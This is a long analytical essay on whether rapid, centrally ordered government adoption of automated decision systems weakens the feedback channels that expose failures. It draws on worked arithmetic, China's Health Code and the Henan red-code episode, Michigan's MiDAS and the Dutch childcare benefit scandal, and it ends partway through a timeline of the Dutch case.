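# Does fast, top-down government adoption of AI sacrifice the feedback that catches failures?

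## What counts as a failure, as feedback and as fast adoption

An automated decision system is software that makes or guides an official decision about a person, such as whether a claimant owes money back, whom the police should watch, or which family gets a visit from a social worker. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) uses the term for any technical system "designed to help or replace human decision making". This broad definition is useful because a crude fixed rule can wrong as many people as a neural network can. Governments have used such software for years, largely to cut costs and to direct scarce staff to the most likely cases.

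Some governments now want to use much more AI, and are ordering their offices to adopt it quickly. In top-down adoption, a central authority orders the deployment and sets targets or deadlines that lower offices must meet. In April 2026, for example, the United Arab Emirates ordered half of its government sectors and services to move to AI agents within two years and announced that it would assess ministers partly on their speed, according to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*. The dispute is over what governments lose by adopting AI this way. They learn that their software is wrong through complaints, newspapers, lawsuits, auditors and employees who object, and it's at least plausible that tight deadlines and central orders weaken all of these.

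The type of software affects how hard its errors are to find. The OECD's *Governing with Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes rule-based systems, which follow if-then instructions written by a person, from machine learning, which finds patterns in past data. Anyone who can read a bad rule can work out whom it will hurt. With a deep neural network, even a specialist may struggle to explain a given output, so someone has to check results case by case. Agentic AI carries out a series of actions by itself instead of only giving advice, and it can remove the clerk who might have noticed something odd.

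### Errors, failures and feedback

Every system makes some errors, but it fails when it keeps making wrong or unlawful decisions about people at a rate that its purpose doesn't justify. The rate that can be justified depends on what the software looks for. A false positive is a person whom the system wrongly flags, say as a fraudster or a threat, and how many of its flags are false positives depends heavily on the base rate, the share of the population that really has the trait. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, give the example of a system that scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats, with 99 per cent accuracy. It will catch most of the ten but also flag about 10,000 innocent people, so only about one flag in a thousand is correct despite the system's accuracy.

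Feedback is information about a system's errors that reaches someone able to change it. If a call-centre worker hears the same grievance fifty times a day but has nobody to tell, that information is not feedback. A correction channel is a route by which errors are discovered or stopped: the press, courts, auditors, elections, complaints, staff objections. Different channels miss different errors. Someone who receives a false debt letter has a reason to complain, while a fraudster whom the software missed has a reason to keep quiet. An agency that relies on complaints will therefore hear about false debts but rarely about missed fraud, whereas an auditor who samples files can find both.

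Correction has three parts. Detection means that the failure becomes known, reversal means that the agency stops or fixes the system, and redress means that the people it harmed are compensated. Michigan's MiDAS, which judged unemployment claims for fraud, shows that these can happen years apart. Redden and colleagues date its automated fraud assessments to 2013–2015. *Technology and Public Law* supplies the later dates. The state's auditor reported on the system in 2016. In a 2017 settlement, the agency agreed not to use the automated functions without human review and to refund certain fraud determinations. The state's supreme court did not rule until July 2022 that people could sue state agencies for damages over violations of their constitutional rights, and a $20 million settlement followed in January 2023. Counting from 2013, reversal took two years if it came when the automated assessments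 ended or four if it came with the 2017 settlement, and damages took nine or more.

### What delay costs

The correction lag is the time from a system's first harmful use to its reversal. Its cost is a simple product:

People harmed = decisions per week × share wrong × weeks until reversal

The numbers below are invented. An agency uses software to make 20,000 decisions a week and gets 20 per cent of them wrong, so 4,000 people a week get a wrong decision. A pilot, a limited trial before general use, handles 200 cases a week with the same software.

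| Invented case | Decisions a week | Wrong a week | Weeks until reversal | People harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full use, early stop | 20,000 | 4,000 | 8 | 32,000 |
| Full use, late stop | 20,000 | 4,000 | 150 | 600,000 |
| Pilot, early stop | 200 | 40 | 8 | 320 |

(The sums assume that each decision concerns a different person and that the error rate holds steady. Real systems often hit the same people twice.)

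Scale matters as much as delay here. If a forgotten pilot ran for all 150 weeks, it would harm 6,000 people, a total the full system passes in its second week. The product also shows why detection and reversal should be timed separately. If someone establishes the fault in week 8 of the late-stop case but the agency carries on until week 150, 568,000 of the 600,000 people come to harm after the fault is known, and better detection would not have helped them.

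If 5 per cent of the 4,000 people wronged each week complain, local offices receive 200 complaints. Headquarters sees 100 of them if the offices record half, and ten if they record 5 per cent. A minister who reads only the complaints log and compares it with the week's 20,000 decisions might guess at an error rate of 0.5 per cent in the first case and 0.05 per cent in the second. The true rate is 20 per cent, so even the fuller log understates the problem fortyfold. The difference between the logs still matters a great deal if headquarters acts on a threshold. If it opens an inquiry after 800 complaints, the same software will have wronged 32,000 people over 8 weeks in the first case and 320,000 over 80 weeks in the second.

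### What a pilot can and can't catch

Pilots work well for catching common errors, but they reduce complaints along with harm. If 40 people are wronged each week, two complain and the better-run office records one, which nobody will notice. A pilot catches less common errors only if someone deliberately checks its cases instead of waiting for complaints.

Suppose someone does check all 1,600 cases from the eight weeks. An error that strikes one case in five will turn up about 320 times. An error that strikes one case in 1,000 has this chance of turning up even once:

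1 − 0.999^1,600 ≈ 0.80

So there is about one chance in five that the trial ends with a clean sheet. The agency then goes to full use, and the error it never saw wrongs 20 people a week, or about a thousand a year. Raising the chance of a single sighting to 95 per cent takes about 3,000 cases, and a single sighting is easy to dismiss as a fluke. (These numbers are invented too, though the formula is standard.)

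Even this overstates what pilots can catch, because it assumes that errors fall at random. Software that misreads the income of seasonal workers could look perfect in a city with few of them, however many cases the trial covers. A trial also measures people's behaviour before they have learned what the system looks for and adapted to it. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that citizens under surveillance, for example, switch to coded language or leave their phones at home.

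Redden and colleagues looked for systems that governments had paused or cancelled, and found 61. Three ended during development, nine after a pilot or test and 31 after implementation, while 18 were bans or moratoriums that the researchers classed as pre-emptive. These counts don't show that pilots rarely work. Some of the 31 may have passed one, but a system dropped quietly during a trial seldom makes the news, so it is less likely to be on the list.

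### Speed, command and regime are separate variables

Adoption counts as fast here when a system reaches its full caseload before anyone has checked the outcomes of its early cases. A two-year rollout might therefore be slow for a fixed rule with a good audit but reckless for software that nobody has learned to test.

Fast adoption is distinct from central command, and both are distinct from autocracy. According to the OECD, governments compressed years of technological change into weeks and months during the COVID-19 pandemic, including in countries with elections and free courts. Australia, a democracy, ran its national debt-recovery system, Robodebt, for nearly four years. The Los Angeles police force had its own predictive software, which no national order required. An autocracy is not always centrally run, either. In China's Henan province in 2022, local officials reportedly turned bank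 depositors' COVID health codes red to keep them from travelling to a protest, according to Anastasopoulos and Lian.

A slow municipal trial in Denmark and a national two-year target in the Emirates, for example, differ on all three variables, so comparing them can't show which variable caused any difference in results.

Regime type, at least, has a standard measure. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), published by the V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg, uses expert-coded data to sort countries into four types as of the end of 2025.

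| Type | Test | Countries | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal democracy | Free and fair elections, plus courts and a legislature that constrain the executive, civil liberties and equality before the law | 31 | Australia, Netherlands, Denmark |
| Electoral democracy | Free and fair multiparty elections, with satisfactory freedom of expression and association | 56 | United States, United Kingdom, Poland |
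| Electoral autocracy | Multiparty elections, without enough of those freedoms | 57 | Singapore, India, Hungary |
| Closed autocracy | No multiparty elections for the executive, and no basic freedoms | 35 | China, United Arab Emirates, Vietnam |

The top row corresponds most closely to an open state, which has competitive elections, a free press and independent courts, and the bottom row to a closed state, which lacks all three. The 113 countries in the middle have some correction channels and lack others, or have weak versions of them. Even the line between democracy and autocracy is uncertain. Nord and colleagues count 87 democracies and 92 autocracies, but say measurement error could put the number of democracies anywhere from 74 to 95.

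Using these labels to explain how a state handles bad software calls for two cautions. First, a country's label can change. The United States was classed as a liberal democracy for more than fifty years, until 2025, and Michigan's fraud software ran and failed during that period. Second, the label is an average over many institutions, while a given failure usually depends on one or two of them. Nord and colleagues find that 44 countries are growing more autocratic and that 32 of them have stepped up media censorship, the most common tactic. In such a country, the press may stop exposing faulty systems well before the country's label changes.

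### Failures that nobody exposed

The worst difficulty in comparing open and closed states is the hidden-failure problem. The evidence comes from the feedback channels being studied, so a failure that nobody exposes is missing from the record, and a state that suppresses exposure can look better than it is.

Public databases of AI incidents rely on media coverage, so they miss incidents that went unreported, as *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) acknowledges about its own sample of 1,901 incidents. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) reports that entries in one such database, the AI Incident Database, come almost exclusively from English-language media, and warns that such data typically reflect reporting behaviour more than how often incidents occur. In another database, AIAAIC, three countries account for 60 per cent of the incidents, according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*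 (2025), which also finds that developing countries are especially poorly represented in such collections. A country's absence from these databases is therefore not evidence that its software works well.

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that a raw count mixes people's willingness to report, the scale on which a system operates and how often it does harm, and that analysts treat missing data as an absence of harm. Before a failure shows up in a count, someone has to detect it, attribute it to the system, record it and disclose it, and a database has to pick it up. Losses at these five steps multiply. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of all failures get through each step in one state and a quarter in another. About 31 in 1,000 failures would reach the record in the first state and about one in 1,000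 in the second, a thirtyfold difference even if their software were equally bad. Legal duties to report do little to fill the gap. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues found AI-specific duties only in the European Union, California and, from 2027, New York, and the two American laws cover just a handful of frontier developers.

The list of 61 cancelled systems has a narrower version of the problem. It includes no closed autocracies because Redden and colleagues searched in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand. There, they relied on experts' tips and information that was already public, and they say the list may not be exhaustive.

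Undetected failures also distort measures of how long correction takes, though this is easier to miss. A failure that is still running unexposed has no end date, so it is missing from any average of how long failures last. The known cases therefore probably make every state look quicker to correct failures than it is, closed states most of all. But the closed-state failures that foreigners hear about may be the ones too big to hide, which could make those states look worse, case for case. Mengesha and colleagues treat the number of recorded incidents as a minimum, and decline to give an estimate where the plausible range spans more than a factor of a hundred. That seems the right way to treat totals for closed states. Researchers can still follow individual documented failures through detection, reversal and redress, and ask what led to each step.

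There are three views about what such cases will show. The first is that adoption by command keeps a state from seeing its mistakes, because the software repeats rulers' own beliefs back to them while the people who know better stay silent. *Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) argues a version of this about autocracies. The second is that open institutions are good at detecting failures but much worse at reversing them. Its supporters can point to Michigan and Australia, where Redden and colleagues found that harmful systems continued for years despite reviews, press coverage and lawsuits. The third is that central drive can also help correct failures, since an office with the power to impose a system everywhere can also withdraw it everywhere, and that delaying adoption harms people too.

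## The view that adoption by command blinds the state

The case against adoption by command starts from the idea that a government is a feedback system, which acts, registers the result and adjusts. The mathematician Norbert Wiener described AI this way in its early days, and Farrell and colleagues, who are political scientists, apply the description to regimes. A government enacts a policy and then tries to find out whether it worked. In a democracy, it learns this from voters, opposition parties and journalists. They are often biased or badly informed, but they can criticise without going to prison, and between them they expose many mistakes. Autocrats who have silenced these critics still need to know what is going wrong, so they have long made do with petitions, domestic spies and secret opinion polls.

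The historian Yuval Noah Harari has argued that machine learning favours tyranny, because a dictator can gather everyone's data in one place and learn from it what people want. Farrell and colleagues think it's more likely to mislead the dictator. An algorithm improves when its predictions are checked against outcomes, but in an autocracy the leader's ideology shapes which outcomes count as success and how officials interpret them. The leader then sees his own prejudices in the output and takes them for facts about the country.

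Such an error can last indefinitely. Suppose two districts have equal amounts of crime, but police made 60 of last year's 100 arrests in the first because they patrolled it more. Software trained on those arrests would send 60 per cent of patrols there. Officers find crime where they look for it, so the first district would again produce 60 of 100 arrests and the forecast would seem correct. Officials could not detect the mistake from the arrest data, so someone outside the system would have to object. Farrell and colleagues accept that democracies build biased systems too, but they argue that people in a democracy can see the bias, protest and seek redress with some chance of success, whereas an autocracy leaves the matter to officials who share the prejudice.

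In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott argued that modern states reduce complex societies to categories they can count, and that their large schemes fail when planners impose these simplified categories over local knowledge. Anastasopoulos and Lian see AI surveillance as a more advanced attempt to do the same thing. In their view, more measurement can leave a state less informed, because citizens learn how to avoid being flagged and officials adjust the statistics to satisfy their superiors.

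### Officials judged on numbers

Orders from the top usually come with numerical targets, and the people judged by those targets often report the results themselves. For decades, China's local officials could win promotion through rapid economic growth. According to Farrell and colleagues, these officials often manipulated the figures, or boosted growth for a while and left the long-term problems to their successors. During Xi Jinping's campaign against rural poverty, which Xi presented as a victory for big data and AI, some officials moved villagers into city apartments to improve the poverty statistics. The villagers fell back into poverty, and Xi came to doubt "uniform quantitative targets".

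Better reporting technology doesn't remove the motive to hide bad news. China built an internet-based system for reporting disease after the SARS epidemic of 2003. When a SARS-like illness appeared in Wuhan in late 2019, the local authorities bypassed the system, punished Li Wenliang, the doctor who had raised the alarm, and kept announcing "no new cases" until important local political meetings were over.

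Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that officials suppress alerts when their superiors demand stability and inflate threats when their superiors demand vigilance. Firms that sell surveillance software have their own reasons to overstate its reliability.

An AI rollout with a deadline creates a similar motive. If a minister's assessment depends partly on speed, as in the Emirates, a subordinate gains little by reporting in month 20 that an AI agent is mishandling one case in ten. This seems a fair inference, though none of the Chinese examples involved an order to adopt AI. But it also applies to democracies, where a deadline gives an official in London or Canberra the same reason to keep quiet. Any difference between the systems lies in whether someone outside the hierarchy can contradict the report.

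### Advisers chosen for loyalty

*Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) uses game theory to explain why many rulers don't appoint people who tell the truth, though in principle they could. The ruler in the model is vulnerable to overthrow with probability q, but can't tell whether she is. A safe policy protects her but reduces her payoff, while a risky policy avoids that loss but brings her down if she is vulnerable. She appoints an adviser to find out which policy she needs. His competence, θ, is the probability that he reads the situation correctly, from ½ (a coin toss) to 1.

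The trouble is that an adviser who believes she is vulnerable can tell her that all is well and collect a reward, R, from the opponents who replace her. If he reports honestly, he gets a wage, w. If he lies and she survives anyway, he suffers a punishment, π. He will lie when

R > w + [(1 − q)(1 − θ) / (qθ)] × (w + π)

The part in square brackets shrinks as competence grows. For example, with an invented wage of 1, a punishment of 4 and a one-in-five chance that the ruler is vulnerable, an adviser who is right 60 per cent of the time will lie only for a reward above about 14, while one who is right 90 per cent of the time will lie for anything above about 3. The less competent adviser needs a larger reward because he is less sure that the ruler is vulnerable and so runs a greater risk of punishment, not because he is more virtuous.

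The ruler therefore gives up some competence in her advisers to get loyalty, and she gives up more when losing power would be worse for her. Repression makes losing power worse, because a ruler who has executed her rivals can expect to be executed if she falls. She then picks weaker advisers, gets worse advice and ends up in what Egorov and Sonin call an "informational bubble", even though each of her choices was rational.

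Egorov and Sonin concede that models like theirs are simplistic by construction. The decline also need not happen at the same speed everywhere. Egorov told Kellogg Insight in *How Autocracies Unravel* (2023) that China had kept returning to the start of this process by changing its president every decade, a practice that ended when it removed term limits under Xi.

The paper suggests why a ruler would find software tempting, though software isn't its subject. A program seems to offer competent advice without the risk that the adviser will defect for better prospects under the opposition. Those who think adoption by command blinds the state reply that the program's data still come from officials and citizens, who have as much reason to mislead the ruler as before.

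### Models trained on what people dare to say

Some evidence supports that reply. In *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, Farrell (2023) describes the 2022 essay's arguments as "plausibility claims" and points to a proper test by Eddie Yang, then a doctoral student in San Diego. Yang took ten million posts from Weibo, a Chinese network similar to Twitter, and scored their political sensitivity with a model from a Chinese social media company. He then simulated how well censorship software could learn from posts like these.

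It learned badly because, after decades of censorship, people don't post the things a censor would most need to recognise in a crisis. Adding more Weibo posts hardly helped, which counts against the popular idea that the quantity of China's data will be decisive. Adding posts by Chinese speakers on Twitter, which China didn't censor, improved accuracy significantly.

Yang's result is the best evidence for the blindness view, but it is about censorship. Someone who would never criticise the party online may still report her income honestly, so fear should damage a model of political opinion much more than a model that calculates pensions. The Twitter result also suggests that a closed state can partly work around the problem by borrowing data from open ones, though Farrell cautions that people outside China don't talk quite as people inside it would if they were free to.

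Fear can mislead a ruler even when the software is poor. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that citizens who believe in an all-seeing algorithm censor themselves well beyond what the state can really monitor. The ruler sees calm and can't tell how much of it is contentment. Software that deletes complaints makes this worse. Farrell and colleagues mention a 2013 study which speculated that China was slow to remove some online grievances because the leadership found them useful, and faster deletion would cost the leadership that information. (It has other sources, including internal reports from lower offices, which researchers have studied separately.)

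### Fewer people to object

A clerk who sees that a decision makes no sense can question it, delay it or tell a superior. Anastasopoulos told Gultasli, in *Assoc. Prof. Anastasopoulos*, that replacing such people with prediction software is risky because the software does well on average cases and poorly on unusual ones. Its errors therefore fall on people whose circumstances a human official might have recognised as odd. He calls this "automated majoritarianism". Leaders may like the change anyway, because they can choose software that follows their preferences more closely than an independent expert official would.

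Anastasopoulos sees the same pressure in democracies, where the usual motive is to cut costs. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) likewise lists the automation of officials' discretion among the ways AI as capable as human experts could upset free societies. So this mechanism depends on how much a government automates, and regime type matters mainly for whether people who get a wrong decision can take their complaint elsewhere.

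### The arithmetic of rare threats

Anastasopoulos and Lian add a statistical argument, which they call the autocrat's calibration dilemma. Prediction software gives each person a score, and someone has to decide how high a score counts as a threat. If the threshold is low, the police catch more real opponents but also harass more innocent people, some of whom then become opponents. Raising it means they harass fewer innocent people but miss more real threats.

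Their example of a million people, ten of them real threats, shows how bad the choice can be. Here, "99 per cent accurate" is assumed to mean that the software classifies 99 per cent of each group correctly.

| | Real threats | Innocent people |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9.9 | 9,999.9 |
| Not flagged | 0.1 | 989,990.1 |
| Total | 10 | 999,990 |

About ten of the roughly 10,010 flags are correct. Checking every flag at half an hour each would take one officer about 5,000 hours, or two and a half years of full-time work. If the police skip the checks, they will act against about 10,000 innocent people to reach the ten real threats.

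A stricter threshold doesn't solve the problem. Suppose it cuts the share of innocent people flagged from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent but catches only seven of the ten threats. More than 99 per cent of the flags are still wrong, and the system has cleared three dangerous people. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect autocrats to swing between the two errors, tightening control around sensitive moments and loosening it abruptly after a backlash, a pattern they call "threshold whiplash". Since 2022, large platforms in China have had to file details of their recommendation systems in a national registry of algorithms, which Anastasopoulos and Lian read as a record of a continual struggle over how much error to tolerate.

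Their claim that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic is too strong. If software caught all ten threats and wrongly flagged only one innocent person in 100,000, half its flags would be right. Better AI can shrink the problem a great deal as long as people's behavior stays the same. The stronger part of their argument is that behavior changes, so last month's accuracy is a poor guide to this month's.

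The same arithmetic applies to open states. A democratic intelligence agency that used the same software to scan a million people for ten terrorists would also flag 10,000 innocent people. A closed state would be right far more often if it looked for something common. If 5 per cent of a million benefit claimants are cheating, the 99 per cent accurate system flags 49,500 cheats and 9,500 honest people, so about 84 per cent of its flags are right.

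Closed states differ from open ones mostly in what happens to the 10,000. In an open state, some of them will complain, sue or talk to a reporter. A judge who throws out a case limits the harm and gives the agency a reliable record of an error, which it can use to start estimating how often it is wrong. In a closed state, protesting against a flag can look like proof that the flag was right, and the officer who would have to admit the mistake may be judged on vigilance. Closed states also have to hunt for critics who would identify themselves in a country with a legal opposition.

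Even so, the dilemma only troubles a ruler who is harmed in some way by false positives. A ruler may tolerate almost any number of false positives if the people wrongly flagged belong to a minority that can't push back, and China's policing systems in Xinjiang may be an example. Anastasopoulos and Lian also accept that AI works well for autocrats on narrower tasks, such as recognising a person whose photograph is on file.

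### How the Health Code worked

Their main example is China's Health Code, a phone-based pass that sorted people by their risk of carrying COVID-19. It first appeared in February 2020, and Liu (2021), in *Seeing Like a State, Enacting Like an Algorithm*, reports that almost every Chinese city had a version by the end of March. *COVID-19 and Health Code* reports that it reached more than 300 cities and at least 900 million users. Adoption was fast, but it wasn't simply commanded from the center, since most cities ran their own systems and the national and provincial versions came later.

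Users entered their identity number, symptoms, recent travel and contacts, and the system combined these with location data and health records to assign a colour. According to *Contact Tracing Apps*, people with a green code could move about, while those with a yellow or red code had to isolate for 7 to 14 days. Inspectors checked the codes at the entrances to housing estates, shops, offices and stations. *Red, Yellow, Green*, by Tao, Zhao and Zeuthen, describes a later phase in which a person's code turned yellow a few days after they failed to register a valid negative test.

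*Digital risk distribution and COVID-19* reports that the authorities never published exactly how the system assigned colours, and that people asking for corrections overloaded its hotline. Liu, who worked with two assistants to interview 38 users in spring 2020, describes a student in Tianjin whose code turned red for no reason he could think of. The inspector wouldn't let him into his housing estate, so he climbed the wall. The hotline could only file an appeal and couldn't tell him what was wrong. The code turned green again at two in the morning, without explanation. Two years later, a man in Beijing cleared a flag that was also unexplained by filling in forms and taking a test, according to the South China Morning Post.

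Both men got their codes fixed, the student within a day. But if nobody explains an error, the public can't tell whether the same fault affects thousands of others. Liu's interviews can't show how common such faults were, because the sample was small and young, and all but one interviewee had only ever had green codes.

The interviews do show that fear distorted the data. A law student with a chronic cough left it off the symptom form because she expected trouble, and others invented answers to save time or avoid quarantine. A bus driver told one passenger that he had stopped checking codes because people made the information up.

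They also complicate the idea that front-line staff are a safeguard. Inspectors let through neighbours they knew, and one Shanghai estate admitted anyone who spoke the local dialect. Elsewhere, officials who feared punishment for an outbreak overruled green codes, and one made a journalist from Hubei, where the pandemic began, stay home for two extra weeks. Liu concludes that the Health Code gave the state new powers to see and intervene, but that what it could see was still considerably limited, even in an authoritarian state during an emergency.

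### The red codes in Henan

In April 2022, four rural banks in Henan province stopped letting customers withdraw their savings. Police later said a criminal gang had controlled several local banks and taken money out through fictitious loans (Central Banking, *Chinese authorities step in amid banking crisis in Henan*). Depositors travelled to Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, to protest. In June, Chang and Luo (2022) reported in *Protesters in China accuse city officials of abusing its COVID passport app* that several depositors' COVID app codes had turned red when they scanned in at the city's main station.

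Sixth Tone's *Zhengzhou Officials Punished Over Red Health Code Saga* gives much of the timeline. A depositor in Qingdao found her Zhengzhou code red on 11 June, before she had set off. Another, in Zhengzhou, got a red code on 14 June along with four members of her family, and all five codes turned green the same day after heavy media coverage. *Depositors seeing red in Henan as probe made into possible bank fraud* (Cao, 2022) reports that Zhengzhou's disciplinary authorities announced an investigation on 17 June. Five days later, they published their finding that officials had turned 1,317 depositors' codes red, including those of 871 people who weren't in the province.

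The state-run China Daily reports in *Culprits punished in Henan health code scandal* that Feng Xianbin and his deputy, Zhang Linlin, made the decision and had three others carry it out. Feng, who headed the social governance department of the city's epidemic command centre, lost his party and government posts. Zhang received a serious warning and a demotion, and the other three got demerits.

On 8 July, sixteen days after the announcement, codes turned red again. Around 400 depositors had planned to arrive in Zhengzhou that day. *Henan Bank Depositors Continue to Worry About Red Health Code* (2022) reports that nine depositors from different provinces contacted Sixth Tone. One, in Shandong, said her code went green within minutes of a call to Zhengzhou's city hotline. The city's data bureau blamed a system upgrade and said it had fixed the errors by 8 a.m.

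One can read all this as a failure of feedback. Nothing in the system stopped a few officials from declaring 1,317 people a health risk for political reasons, and it took national news coverage for the victims to get their codes back. The officials faced only internal party discipline, as a lawyer pointed out to Sixth Tone, and such misuse apparently happened again afterward. The official announcement didn't explain how the officials had obtained the banks' customer data.

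The episode can equally be read as a local abuse that public anger and higher authorities corrected. No central policy called for it. The depositors complained online and to journalists, some codes went green within days, and the people responsible faced punishment within two weeks, a faster response than Michigan's benefit claimants got. After the second wave, a commentary in the *People's Daily*, the party's own newspaper, demanded severe penalties.

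The second reading better fits the detection and the first reversal, while the first reading better fits what happened afterwards, when depositors were still without their savings and some had red codes again. But the depositors had unusual advantages that the student in Tianjin lacked. There were more than a thousand of them, they shared a grievance and a chat group, and they were complaining about city officials, whom the party could punish with little harm to itself. The case is also weak evidence about calibration. Anastasopoulos, citing Gultasli, gives it as an example of false positives, but officials in Zhengzhou changed the codes on purpose, so the red codes did not result from a threshold set too low.

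### The end of zero-COVID

The Health Code served China's "zero-COVID" policy, which for nearly three years used lockdowns and other strict controls to suppress every outbreak. Farrell and colleagues, writing before the policy ended, saw it as succeeding by one crude measure, infections, while lockdowns left people hungry and the economy in trouble. In October 2022, banners attacking the surveillance state and the "dictator" appeared on a Beijing bridge. In November, protesters in several cities held up blank sheets of paper, which had no words to censor. On 7 December, the government announced the most sweeping easing of controls since the pandemic began.

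Anastasopoulos and Lian present this as threshold whiplash, which stretches the term, because the leadership dropped a policy rather than moving a cut-off in software. It also isn't clear that the leadership was unaware of the harm the lockdowns did. It may have known and accepted it, in which case the protests mattered because they applied pressure, and better information alone wouldn't have ended the policy sooner. Outsiders can't easily tell which explanation is right. Either way, the authorities detained or pressured some protesters while granting much of what they had asked for, which gave people a reason to stay quiet about the next failure.

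## The view that open institutions also let failures run

For years, the Dutch tax office wrongly accused parents of cheating on their childcare benefit, even though the Netherlands has a free press, independent courts and an elected parliament. Some people conclude from such cases that these institutions catch far fewer failures than their defenders claim, especially when the people harmed are poor, and that regime type therefore explains little about how long a bad system runs.

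One source of this argument is Philip Alston, a lawyer who was the UN's Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty. According to the O'Neill Institute's *Privatization of public services and the risks to human rights*, he based his 2019 report to the General Assembly on visits to Britain and the United States and on 60 submissions from 34 countries. He concluded that governments were using technology meant to help people reach public services to "surveil, target, harass and punish" the poor. In *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty and human rights*, he warned of "stumbling, zombie-like, into a digital welfare dystopia". Both countries he had visited were democracies. He also objected that ministers, and sometimes just their officials, decided to go digital without consulting the public because they saw the change as an administrative matter. If a parliament never debated a system,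 it has little reason to check on it later.

### How an error survives a free press and courts

A person who gets a false demand for money often has no savings, no lawyer and little practice with official websites. *Unprecedented injustice*, a study of Dutch childcare benefits, notes that digital skills are unequally distributed and that the most vulnerable people can suffer when online services make claiming benefits more complicated. The accusation of fraud also makes the person harder to believe. If guilty and innocent people deny fraud equally often, a denial gives the agency no reason to change its mind.

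She doesn't know that 10,000 other people got the same letter, so she argues about her own receipts. The agency has all 10,000 cases, but it has little reason to look for a pattern when each one arrives as a private dispute.

If a claimant argues well, the agency can concede her case. Suppose, hypothetically, that the agency has raised 10,000 false debts of €5,000 each and 200 people contest them. Conceding all 200 cases would cost €1 million, while a ruling that the method is unlawful would put €50 million at risk. The agency will therefore want to settle its weakest cases before a judge can set a precedent, and few claimants will refuse a settlement to help strangers. Australia's welfare agency did something similar with Robodebt by not appealing unfavourable tribunal decisions.

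When a case does reach judgment, the court tends to ask whether the agency applied the rule correctly, and a court that has upheld a rule many times is slow to say that its earlier rulings were wrong. By then, ministers have savings to defend. Alston linked digital welfare reforms to deep cuts in welfare budgets, and a minister who stops such a system has to admit the mistake and find the money elsewhere. Journalists can make it embarrassing to carry on, but it's hard to keep editors interested in the same unfixed error year after year.

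This harm can happen without anyone intending it. Peeters and Widlak (2023), in *Administrative exclusion in the infrastructure-level bureaucracy*, use the Dutch affair to argue that the design of a bureaucracy can itself exclude people, whereas scholars of public administration have often treated burdensome procedures as a hidden policy for discouraging claims. When government offices share data, one office can label a person a fraudster and others will act on the label, but no single clerk has the authority to remove it everywhere. Enbergs, Nouws and Dobbe, in *Unsafe Social Welfare Systems*, call this kind of exclusion "digital cages".

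If all this is right, someone in an open state will often know about a failure early, long before the government acts on it.

### A strict rule and a risk model

Dutch parents receive childcare benefit in advance and settle up with the tax office after the year ends. They pay part of the childcare bill themselves. Until 2019, a parent who couldn't prove that she had paid her whole share could lose the entire year's benefit.

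An invented example shows how harsh the all-or-nothing rule was. A mother's childcare costs €12,000 a year, of which the benefit covers €10,000. She owes the other €2,000 but can prove she paid only €1,400, so €600, or 5 per cent of the bill, is unaccounted for. A proportionate rule would take back 5 per cent of her benefit, or €500, but under the all-or-nothing rule she had to repay all €10,000.

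The tax office could also label a parent guilty of intent or gross negligence, which shut her out of an ordinary payment plan, and it recovered money from other benefits. Blik op nieuws' *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden* describes a mother from whom the office reclaimed large sums over eight years, partly by withholding her rent, healthcare and child allowances. Each deduction left her less able to pay the next demand, and a court in The Hague later spoke of a snowball effect.

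From 2013 until 2020, a risk classification model scored applications by how likely they were to contain an error. It was trained on past applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect, and the office sent the highest-scoring applications to an official for checking. In 2020, the Dutch privacy regulator found that until 2018 the model had used whether an applicant held Dutch nationality as an indicator. Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) lists dual nationality among the risk factors that a later inquiry identified. Apart from the model, anti-fraud teams also investigated whole groups of parents, such as everyone who used a particular childminding agency.

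The model influenced who got checked, while the recovery rule determined how much parents owed for a missing receipt. If the office had checked parents at random under the strict rule, it would still have ruined families, though probably fewer per check, and foreign nationals would have made up a smaller share of those ruined. If it had used the biased model with a proportionate rule, foreign nationals would still have faced unfair checks, but most of their bills would have been small.

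*System failure in the digital welfare state* (Bouwmeester, 2023) gives an estimate of 26,000 people falsely treated as deliberate cheats, but it puts too much of the blame on a risk-detection algorithm, which it presents as the basis of the whole policy. In the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), Sandra Palmen, the state secretary in charge of compensation, lists the five criteria the government uses to decide whether the tax office was biased against a parent. They include stopping the benefit without an individual assessment, demanding too many documents and refusing the benefit over the slightest irregularity. All five concern what officials did with a case after selecting it.

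The model itself still caused harm. Selecting people by nationality wrongs even parents whose papers are in order, and Enbergs and colleagues argue that algorithmic decisions have both created and amplified harm in welfare systems.

The Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, abandoned the all-or-nothing rule in October 2019 without any change to the statute. The strictness therefore came from the tax office's chosen interpretation of the law, which the court had endorsed for years.

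### From the first warnings to the fall of the cabinet

*The implosion of the Dutch surveillance welfare state* (Fenger and Simonse, 2024) traces the Dutch emphasis on benefit fraud to the 1990s. This emphasis led to a Fraud Act with heavy penalties, even for administrative errors. In 2013, television reporters revealed that gangs had brought Bulgarians to the Netherlands to register at Dutch addresses and claim benefits, and politicians demanded a harder line.

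| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2013 | The tax office introduces the risk model and sets up new anti-fraud teams |
| 2014 | It stops payments to about 300 families who use one childminding agency |
| March 2017 | Palmen, then a lawyer at the benefits office, advises in an internal memo that it acted wrongly and should compensate these families |
| August 2017 | The National Ombudsman reports that the office treated 232 of the families with disproportionate harshness |
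| September 2018 | The newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws begin a long series of reports |
| October 2019 | The Council of State abandons the all-or-nothing rule |
| December 2019 | Menno Snel, the state secretary responsible for the tax office, resigns |
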